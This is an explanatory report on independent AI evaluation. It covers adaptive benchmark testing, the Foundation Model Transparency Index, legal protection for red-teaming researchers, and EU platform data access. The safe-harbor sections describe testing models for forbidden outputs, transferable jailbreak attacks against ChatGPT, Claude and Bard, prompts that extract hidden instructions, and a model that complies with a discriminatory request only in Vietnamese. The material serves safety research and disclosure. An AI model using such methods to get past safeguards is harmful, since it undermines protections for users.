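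Asking fewer questions is the simplest way to save money. HELM Long Context uses 100 questions per test. With so few, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the multiple-choice test about novels can't reliably separate the five models that scored between 85% and 89%.

Choosing the questions more carefully gives better value. The method that Stanford CRFM added to HELM in 2025 assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

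chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If its ability is three points higher, the chance is about 95%, so the tester learns little from the answer. The standard measure of information multiplies the chance of success by the chance of failure. By this measure, one well-matched question gives as much information as between five and six of these easy ones. The software therefore keeps estimating the model's ability and picks the next question to match.

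The center fitted the method to results from 183 models on more than 78,000 questions. Given one right and one wrong answer not used in the fitting, the method gave the right one the higher probability about 83% of the time. But it needs results from many earlier models, so it can't be used on a brand-new test. It can also go wrong if a hard question has leaked, because a model that has memorized the answer will look more able than it is.

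Teams can also share software and logs, or accept help from the companies they rank. The Princeton team, which had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, disclosed that it also used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models.

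## Scoring how much developers disclose

Researchers can also assess the companies behind the models by reading what those companies publish. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the term covers frontier models and many weaker ones. The index comes from the same Stanford center as HELM and scores each company out of 100 on how much it discloses about one flagship model and about company practices, such as whistleblower protection. Scoring takes little computing but a lot of labor, and the 2025 edition took a year.

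### From question to score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the current procedure. The team first writes 100 indicators, each a question worth one point. Of the 2025 indicators, 34 concerned the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concerned the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concerned what happens after release. Each indicator has an invented example of a good answer and notes on what earns the point. Outside researchers and an advisory board review the list.

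The team then asks companies to report on all 100 indicators within four to six weeks. If an important company declines, the team searches its public documents instead. It did this for six companies in 2025, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. Anthropic was one of the six, so its model helped gather the evidence about it, though the team checked everything the agent found.

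Two team members separately score every indicator as yes or no. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them or supply more information. This step raised the average score by 9.7 points. The team publishes the scores, along with each company's disclosures and the reasons for the decisions.

Two entries from Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, show where the team draws the line.

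| | Crawling | Data acquisition methods |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If the company crawls the web for data, what is the crawler's name and how can websites opt out? | What methods does the company use to acquire the data for building the model? |
| Disclosure | The crawler is GPTBot. Site owners can block it in their robots.txt file (which tells crawlers what to skip) or block the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for it. | The data include public information from the internet, information accessed through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. |
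| Score | 1 | 0 |

The notes on data acquisition list six methods, plus "other", and the company is supposed to say which it uses. OpenAI's answer combines some of them, for instance by not distinguishing customers' chats from trainers' work, and doesn't mention whether models generated any of the data. The score of zero is defensible, although a lenient scorer might have given the point.

OpenAI's answer about crawling is complete, but it mainly helps website owners who want to block GPTBot. It doesn't reveal which pages OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI scored zero on the indicators for the amount, languages and subjects of the data it used. Companies can also earn some points without having the information. For example, a company can earn the point for energy use by explaining that its computing provider hasn't supplied the figure.

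### Three editions

The figures below come from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and Wan and colleagues.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (scored as one), 85 | IBM, 95 |
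| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who gathered the information | Index team | Companies | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

The 2025 paper gives two scores each for Meta (31 and 28) and Anthropic (46 and 43). Only the higher scores produce the reported average, so this report uses them.

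The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, but there is newer evidence on narrower questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases in August and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' documentation into trading cards so readers can compare what companies disclosed about individual models, including some from 2026.

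### Which comparisons across years are valid

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but neither change is a clean measure of transparency.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same questions and the same standard for awarding a point, so it's reasonable to compare their scores. But in 2023 the team counted only public information it could find, while in 2024 companies could disclose new information in their reports. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. Without them, the average would have been about 44, so most of the rise from 2023 came from information companies released during the scoring process.

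The 2024 and 2025 totals are not really comparable, because the team replaced more than half of the questions, made some of the others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. The overall average fell 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points came from the change in companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

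Comparing ranks within a fixed group is safer. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. The new questions could still explain part of this drop.

The best comparison is between a company's answers to the same question in different years. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs put its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither disclosed this in 2025. The two editions covered different models, so the companies hadn't withdrawn any information, but the public knew less about each company's newer model than about its older one.

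### What a score can and can't establish

A company earns a point by making a public statement that meets the team's standard, but the statement could still be false. IBM reported spending $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million on processing data. Checking those figures would require an auditor with access to IBM's accounts.

A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, either. A company can earn points by publishing alarming test results. One indicator covers whether the company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, and as worded, a company could earn the point even if its policy were to sue them.

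Equal weights also hide which subjects a company is open about. In 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek had similar scores, 35 and 32. OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and none on computing or basic facts about the model, while DeepSeek earned 20% on risks, 44% on computing and 75% on basic facts. A safety researcher would probably find OpenAI more forthcoming, and an engineer trying to reproduce a model would prefer DeepSeek.

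The answers to individual questions are therefore more useful to an evaluator than the totals. Only four of the 13 companies had tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much the overlap inflated the scores. Five companies said they gave outside researchers free credits. A university planning a study could look up these answers first, then ask the developer for whatever is missing.

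### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism came within weeks of the first edition. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, described transparency as "openness in good faith" and argued that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies. His co-authors on the full critique included colleagues from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

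The critics' main objection was that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Many questions were about banning users or handling customers' data, which makes little sense for a model that anyone can download and run privately. By the critics' count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only three points, while GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had kept secret, still scored 48. The critics also found factual errors. For example, the team had overlooked information in the BLOOM-Z paper. The critics rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%.

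The index's creators replied, in correspondence that the critics quote, that releasing weights counted toward six indicators and that a developer could earn the privacy points by stating that it didn't store or sell user data. The critics acknowledged that they had overlooked one of the six in an earlier draft, but pointed out that GPT-4 had earned the other five without releasing its weights. That is a strong answer, since it means that releasing weights, which many researchers care about most, was worth only one extra point.

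Later editions dealt with some of the complaints. The team now leaves out academic and nonprofit developers, whose practices differ from those of companies. It gives credit for a reproducible evaluation only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and no longer gives a point for a description as vague as "text generation". Bommasani and colleagues also conceded that the team had made many points easy to earn, and that companies can game a transparency score.

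The critics had predicted such gaming, calling the index mostly a "pay-to-win game" that companies could win by hiring people to write documents. The 2025 results partly support this. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the team's own examples, and companies that put in more effort scored higher. But the critics expected the biggest companies to benefit most, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished behind two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

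### Relying on companies to report on themselves

Bommasani and colleagues had good reasons for asking companies to write their own reports. A company knows its own documents and can clear up ambiguities, and its report saves the researchers weeks of searching. But the arrangement makes the team dependent on the companies it grades. For example, a company helps choose which of its models to report on and may favor the one it has been most open about.

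A company can also refuse to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted (74%) wrote reports. In 2025 only seven of 23 (30%) did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company told the team that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third was too busy. The team still scored six companies that hadn't written reports, because those companies were too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score, so refusing can spare a company an embarrassing result. A university that wants to prevent this should announce in advance which companies it will score whether or not they cooperate.

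Who writes the report also seems to affect the score. In 2025, company-written reports averaged 54 and team-written ones 25. Companies can reveal things that no outsider could find, such as how they organize their staff, but companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 of the six points, and the others earned 3.5. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the gap is much narrower on these indicators but still there.

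This makes some of the most striking changes in score hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Part of the fall was real, because its flagship had changed from a downloadable model to a closed one, but the missing report may explain some of it. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but it responded at length to its draft scores and lost only five points.

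The researchers also have ties to the industry. The Stanford center has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and one of the project's leading researchers joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships had no effect on the results and that the scores were final before the researcher changed jobs. Readers can check IBM's score by reading its answers and rescoring them.

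### Whether companies changed their behavior

There is good evidence that the index gets companies to publish more information. Companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs and Writer revealed the carbon emissions from building their models. AI21 Labs also released its first model card (a document describing a model and its limits) for the model under review. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say some did so for the first time because of the index.

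Such openness may not last. AI21 Labs, which had also reported its computing and energy use in 2024, gave none of these figures for its next model. Some companies were under pressure from customers as well as from the index, and told the team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of being scored, using an approach from research on face recognition. A 2017 audit had found that three commercial systems performed much worse on some demographic groups than on others. A year later those three had improved considerably, while two systems that the first audit hadn't covered still showed large gaps, which suggests that the audit made a difference. In the index, by contrast, the six companies scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight that had been in the first edition.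 The newcomers could read the published questions before writing their reports, so this isn't a clean test, but it provides little evidence that an earlier score had changed a company's habits.

None of this shows whether companies treat data workers better, test more carefully or use less energy. A company can earn the point for data labor by publishing low wages without raising them. To find out whether practices changed, researchers would need to track wages over several years or interview the people who set them. Lauren Kogen did something similar for an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. She read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly had an influence.

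The next edition may be harder to interpret because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the index team has matched its questions to the official template. If companies become more open about their data, the law will be a more likely cause than the index.

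## Protecting researchers who test without permission

Researchers take little legal risk when they read and score what a company publishes, but they can take more when they test its model for flaws, because they have to try to get past a safeguard to learn whether it works. They ask a released model for things that the company's usage policy forbids, such as hateful text or help with fraud, and record how often the model complies. The terms of service usually prohibit this, whatever the reason.

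### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty for testing without permission is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had been testing whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. A ban could also disrupt a university group's other projects, which may run on the same account.

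The threat of suspension can also narrow a study. *Masterkey*, a study of chatbot safeguards, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Longpre et al. relied largely on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who gave up such research altogether.

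Breaking the terms of service is also a breach of contract, so the company could sue for its losses. Those losses would normally be small for a few thousand paid queries, and suing a university would attract bad publicity, so a lawsuit seems much less likely than a ban.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more worrying because it allows criminal charges as well as civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer. But courts have narrowed it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to use information on a computer don't break the act just by using it for an improper purpose. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court found that academics could test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles without committing a crime under the act, even though the sites' terms forbade it. A researcher who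 logs in normally and asks questions the terms forbid therefore has a reasonable defense. One who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover studies of bias, which aren't obviously about security.

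Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software.

### The two promises

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal one, is not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorized under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

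The second promise is technical, because the first wouldn't keep a researcher's account open. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended.

To make this workable, researchers would register a project in advance, giving their names, institution, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the company's software flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and, if they found none, could suspend the account as usual. If they found one, they would check that the institution was on an agreed list, that the violations fitted the plan, and that the researcher hadn't broken the reporting rules. They could still suspend the account if they had doubts, but would have to give the researcher's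 supervisor or institution a reason. In another version, universities would approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access keys.

Researchers would have duties too. They would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete every copy.

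The proposal depends heavily on who decides whether research was in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had limited safe harbors at the time but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, which made the promise easy to withdraw. Under the proposal, a researcher could defend the work in court if the company sued anyway. Ideally, an impartial reviewer would hear appeals of suspensions, using published criteria and a fixed deadline, such as 30 days. The National AI Research Resource would help choose the approved institutions.

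Such a list would help a professor more than an unaffiliated artist like Southen. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from prosecution. In some places, knowingly generating certain images is a crime, even for research, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

### Company policies in 2024 and since

The 2024 paper compared the policies of seven companies. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a way to appeal against enforcement. The safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, rather than tests of whether a model would produce hate speech or misinformation. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft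 of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear.

In 2026 security research is still better protected than other kinds. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and offers rewards through a bug bounty, but a team studying biased advice would need to check whether the detailed rules cover its work. In January HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop reports that it extends the idea behind the Justice Department's policy to AI safety and unintended behavior. Each company decides whether to adopt it, so researchers have to check whether a particular developer has.

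The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they have given access to, as long as the evaluators follow conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. The promise doesn't cover teams that test without the company's agreement.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, also recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators, along with protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani had co-written the 2024 proposal, so the endorsement was not fully independent. The frontier AI law California passed that September protected whistleblowers inside the companies but gave outside testers no safe harbor.

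### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (which lobbies for security research) and a group of academics supported him and widened the request to cover discrimination, infringement and other harmful outputs.

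The academics argued that researchers often have to get around the accounts, usage limits and safeguards that developers put on hosted models. A company might call that illegal circumvention, and the fear of a lawsuit added to researchers' fear of losing their accounts. The academics also argued that the research was fair use, since it copied little or nothing and produced new information about the models.

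The exemption's opponents included a software trade group, a coalition of copyright owners, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that an exemption for any device running AI would soon cover televisions and disc players. They also said that the supporters hadn't identified any technical lock that researchers needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the terms of service.

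The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended against an exemption because section 1201 wasn't preventing the research. Most district courts had held that logging in with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user breaks the terms of service. Usage limits restrict how fast people send requests but don't lock them out. Safeguards don't control access to a work either, since an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them.

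The Office also found no example of a study researchers had dropped because of section 1201. Southen had opened new accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under that section. The Office cited the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection wouldn't prevent suspensions. The final rule in October 2024 denied the request. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the denial was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201," according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

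The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, had favored an exemption. It agreed that most of the conduct fell outside section 1201 but thought that one technique, getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, could fall within it. It also noted that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201, so a researcher willing to break an agreement might still be afraid to violate the statute. The point is fair, but the Office wanted concrete evidence that this had happened. Abandoned studies leave few traces, so a team that drops one on legal advice should keep a dated note of the reason.

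The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that, despite the denial, a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning. But a court might disagree with that reasoning, and it doesn't cover someone who breaks encryption or is accused under the hacking law.

In the current round of reviews, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore last until October 2030. The deadline to petition for new exemptions passed in August 2026, and supporters' evidence is due on December 7.

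### Reporting one flaw to several developers

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers use a standard report form, and that developers accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not just security ones, with a safe harbor for the people who send them. A coordinating center would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

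Suppose the invented housing study finds that a model refuses to write a rental advertisement excluding families with children when asked in English, but agrees when asked in Vietnamese. Such advertisements are generally illegal in the United States. The study's report might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model name, dated version, and whether the team used the app or the API |
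| Time and settings | Dates of the tests, any instructions given to the model |
| Description | The requests and answers in both languages, with steps to repeat the test |
| Rule broken | The developer's ban on discrimination, and federal housing law |
| Frequency | 43 of 50 attempts in Vietnamese, 2 of 50 in English |
| Possible harm | Families lose the chance to rent a home |
| Status | Reported to the developer, not yet public |

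The developer should receive a report of the flaw first, but others may be affected too. A company that runs a rental website on the same model has the same problem and may be able to fix it sooner, by checking advertisements before they appear. Other developers' models may share the flaw because they learned from similar data or because their safety training was also mostly in English. In 2023 researchers developed attacks using downloadable models and found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. If they had told only one company, the others' users would have remained exposed, and publication could have alerted attackers before those companies had prepared a fix.

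Software security already has a body of this kind, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle flaws that affect several products. Discriminatory advertisements are probably outside its usual work. For now, the housing team will probably have to test several models and write to each affected developer itself.

### Whether a safe harbor would protect attackers

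An attacker could pretend to be a researcher, and a company that hesitated to suspend suspicious accounts might allow real harm. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on people's conduct. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it, even if they claimed to be a researcher, and the company could act against them as before.

This is a convincing defense of the legal promise, because a company can sue a fraudster just as well after establishing the facts. It is a weaker defense of the technical promise, because suspending an account later can't undo the harm if someone has already obtained dangerous instructions. Registration would help a lot. If a developer's software flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 30 match registered projects, staff can suspend the other 9,970 as usual and examine the 30 by hand. But someone could steal a registered account,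 and an approved researcher could be careless with the outputs.

A sensible compromise would limit each exemption to the topics on the form and let the company pause an account immediately if the researcher strayed into something like weapons, with a review within days. The Copyright Office also raised the concern that heavy use of someone else's servers costs money and could threaten free or cheap services. Paid accounts with an agreed limit on queries would largely solve that problem. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between wider testing and misuse needed more empirical study.

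### Steps to take before testing

1. Ask the university's ethics board for a decision in writing, even if the study has no human participants in the usual sense. Graders may have to read disturbing material, and a model may reveal personal information.

2. Have the university's lawyers read the terms of service and any model license, and save dated copies. Ask whether the university would defend students as well as staff. Agree on a list of outputs that nobody may try to generate, because possessing them could be a crime.

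3. Decide with the lawyers how to approach the developer. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. An answer may not come: Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions and heard nothing. A refusal would also make it harder to claim later that the team thought it had permission. If the developer has a researcher access program, apply early.

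4. Use an account in the team's real name and keep it separate from the group's other work. Log every prompt and answer with the time, the model version and the person responsible, so that the team can show it kept to its plan.

5. Store harmful outputs in encrypted form and limit who can open them. If a test exposes someone's private data, stop and report it. Delete the data, but keep a note of what happened.

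6. Choose a disclosure date before starting, and put it in the first report to the developer. Ninety days is a reasonable default. Write down what would justify an extension, such as a flaw that several developers need to fix, and decide which details to leave out of the paper if it's still possible to exploit the flaw on that date.

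## Requesting platform data under European law

In the European Union, researchers who have no agreement with a company can ask a national regulator to make it hand over data, which sometimes lets them see more than its customers do. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, created this right, which the academics in the Facebook partnerships didn't have. The right will extend to ChatGPT from January 2027. But the procedure is slow, and by mid-September 2026 regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

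Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 of them, including three that the Commission added on August 31, 2026.

### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must respond without undue delay and provide the data in real time where technically possible. They don't have to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include illegal content, discrimination, and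 harm to elections, consumers, children or mental health.

Paragraph 4 covers data that the public can't see, such as what each user was shown or how the company's internal experiments turned out. Only vetted researchers can get it, and a national regulator must approve them separately for each project. Ireland's media regulator, which handles most of the big platforms, tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

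### The seven conditions for vetting

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the conditions for requesting platform data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of evidence that would show the conditions are met.

1. *Affiliation.* Every applicant must belong to a research organization. This can include a civil society group that does scientific research in support of a public interest mission. An employment contract is good evidence.

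2. *Commercial independence.* Applicants must declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project.

3. *Funding.* The application must name each funder and give the amount and duration of the support, including any grant still under review.

4. *Security.* The team must identify the risks of handling the data and describe its safeguards. A letter from the university can confirm that the team has the facilities it needs. If the data are personal, the team must also show a legal basis for using them and an assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

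5. *Necessity and proportionality.* The team must explain why it needs these particular data for this particular period. If it could get them elsewhere, it has to say why the other source won't do, for instance because the data are unreliable.

6. *Purpose.* The research must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU and assess what the company is doing about it.

7. *Publication.* The team must commit to publishing its results free of charge within a reasonable time.

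The second condition could unexpectedly disqualify AI researchers. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers to applicants' questions, says that an applicant with a commercial interest can't satisfy the condition just by disclosing that interest. A team that runs its tests on free credits from a developer might therefore struggle to qualify for that developer's data, even if it discloses the credits in every paper.

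### From application to data

Applicants use an online portal run by the Commission and must submit a separate application for each platform. To find out what to ask for, they can consult the data catalogue that each company must publish. They can also request data that the catalogue leaves out.

Researchers can apply through the regulator in the country where their university is based or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. In both cases, the regulator in the platform's country makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) records that this was Ireland's regulator for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that applicants can be based outside the EU as long as the risk they study is inside it.

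The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to reject the application with reasons or send the company a "reasoned request". It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. The request specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and how the researchers will get access. The company may have to transmit the data, or it may let the researchers analyze them in a secure environment from which nothing can be downloaded. If a secure environment is used, the regulator must obtain documents showing that it has enough computing power for the research.

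The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds either that it doesn't have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Commission says commercial considerations don't justify an automatic refusal, though they may justify stricter security. Under the DSA, the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

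If the company still objects, it has five working days to propose mediation, which it must pay for. The regulator can decline. If it accepts, it doesn't have to invite the researchers. The two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start mediation, then up to 40 to finish it. If they can't agree, the regulator's decision stands. A researcher whose application fails gets an explanation but has no equivalent right to mediation.

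If everyone used all of the time allowed, these steps would take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or about eight months. A lawsuit could add more time. The Irish law firm Matheson, in an article republished by Mondaq, advises that a platform which thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request in Ireland as soon as it arrives. The firm also warns that the researcher could later lose access for breaking the terms attached to it.

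### The TikTok request

The best-documented application so far failed. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe applying for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The European Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, so the topic was well suited to a data request.

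Some of the data the team requested were public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't supply reliably. The rest were not public and included the company's internal moderation guidelines, content that users had reported, and records of videos reshared outside the app. Two members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, so they were better prepared than most applicants.

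The researchers applied for platform data through the Dutch regulator. On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator refused the request, finding that they had met only two of the seven conditions. Judging by the reasons they list for the refusal, those two were funding and purpose.

All three researchers worked full time at universities and could have met the affiliation requirement, but they failed it because they submitted proof in a language other than English or Irish, the only two that Coimisiún na Meán accepts. They had assumed that Dutch administrative law would govern an application made in the Netherlands, but Irish law applied throughout, and the Dutch regulator's assessment was a non-binding opinion.

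The team hadn't provided enough detail on the other four conditions. Its security plan met the same standards as its successful grant applications, which suggests that the regulator requires considerably more than a research funder does. Timing may also have hurt the team. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported new guidance for applicants on February 20, the day after the refusal.

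Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating the application as a legal filing by the university, with a researcher leading it. They would involve the data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. If several universities took part, they would want contracts setting out who is liable for a data leak. They think they applied too early and advise others to wait until fully prepared.

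The table below applies this advice, along with the kinds of evidence the regulation mentions, to their project.

| What the regulator found lacking | What a new application could include |
|---|---|
| Proof of affiliation | All three employment contracts, with English translations |
| Commercial independence | A signed declaration from each researcher, covering any past work for TikTok, its competitors or influencer agencies |
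| Security and confidentiality | A letter from each university naming the servers and the people who can log in, a data protection assessment, and a contract on liability |
| Need for the data and the period | A list of accounts and hashtags, dates limited to the campaign, a reason for each type of data, and logs of public posts that TikTok's research tool failed to return |
| Publication plans | A list of the totals and comparisons that will appear in the paper, with a minimum group size so that readers can't identify anyone |

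A better draft wouldn't solve every problem with publication. Vetted researchers can't share the data with anyone outside the application, and Coimisiún na Meán says this includes peer reviewers. Another team that wanted to check the result would have to apply separately for the same data. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review, but these don't exist yet, and academics need to publish in the meantime.

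### Results so far

On May 19, 2026, the European Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. Regulators had received 49 applications by then, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission didn't say how many had failed. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that Commission official Victor Alamercery said nobody had obtained data yet, but that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start.

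Four months later, on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still approved none of the applications for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes her talk. An article published earlier that month described AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, as already using vetted access to study Google. But AlgorithmWatch's own account mentions only a request, which is probably what the article was referring to.

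Staffing is one reason for the delay. Irish officials decide most of the applications, and regulators often go through several rounds of questions with an applicant. Regulators in other countries can do some of the early checking, but they are short of staff too. Germany's regulator has taken on several new digital laws, yet the government plans no extra posts for supervising platforms (Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*). Weller also found the companies' data catalogues superficial, which makes it harder for researchers to write precise requests.

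Applying should become somewhat easier once the first request is approved, because the portal will publish a summary of every approved request, which later applicants can use as a model. But the new procedure has delivered no data in more than ten months, so relying on it is a serious risk for anyone on a two-year grant.

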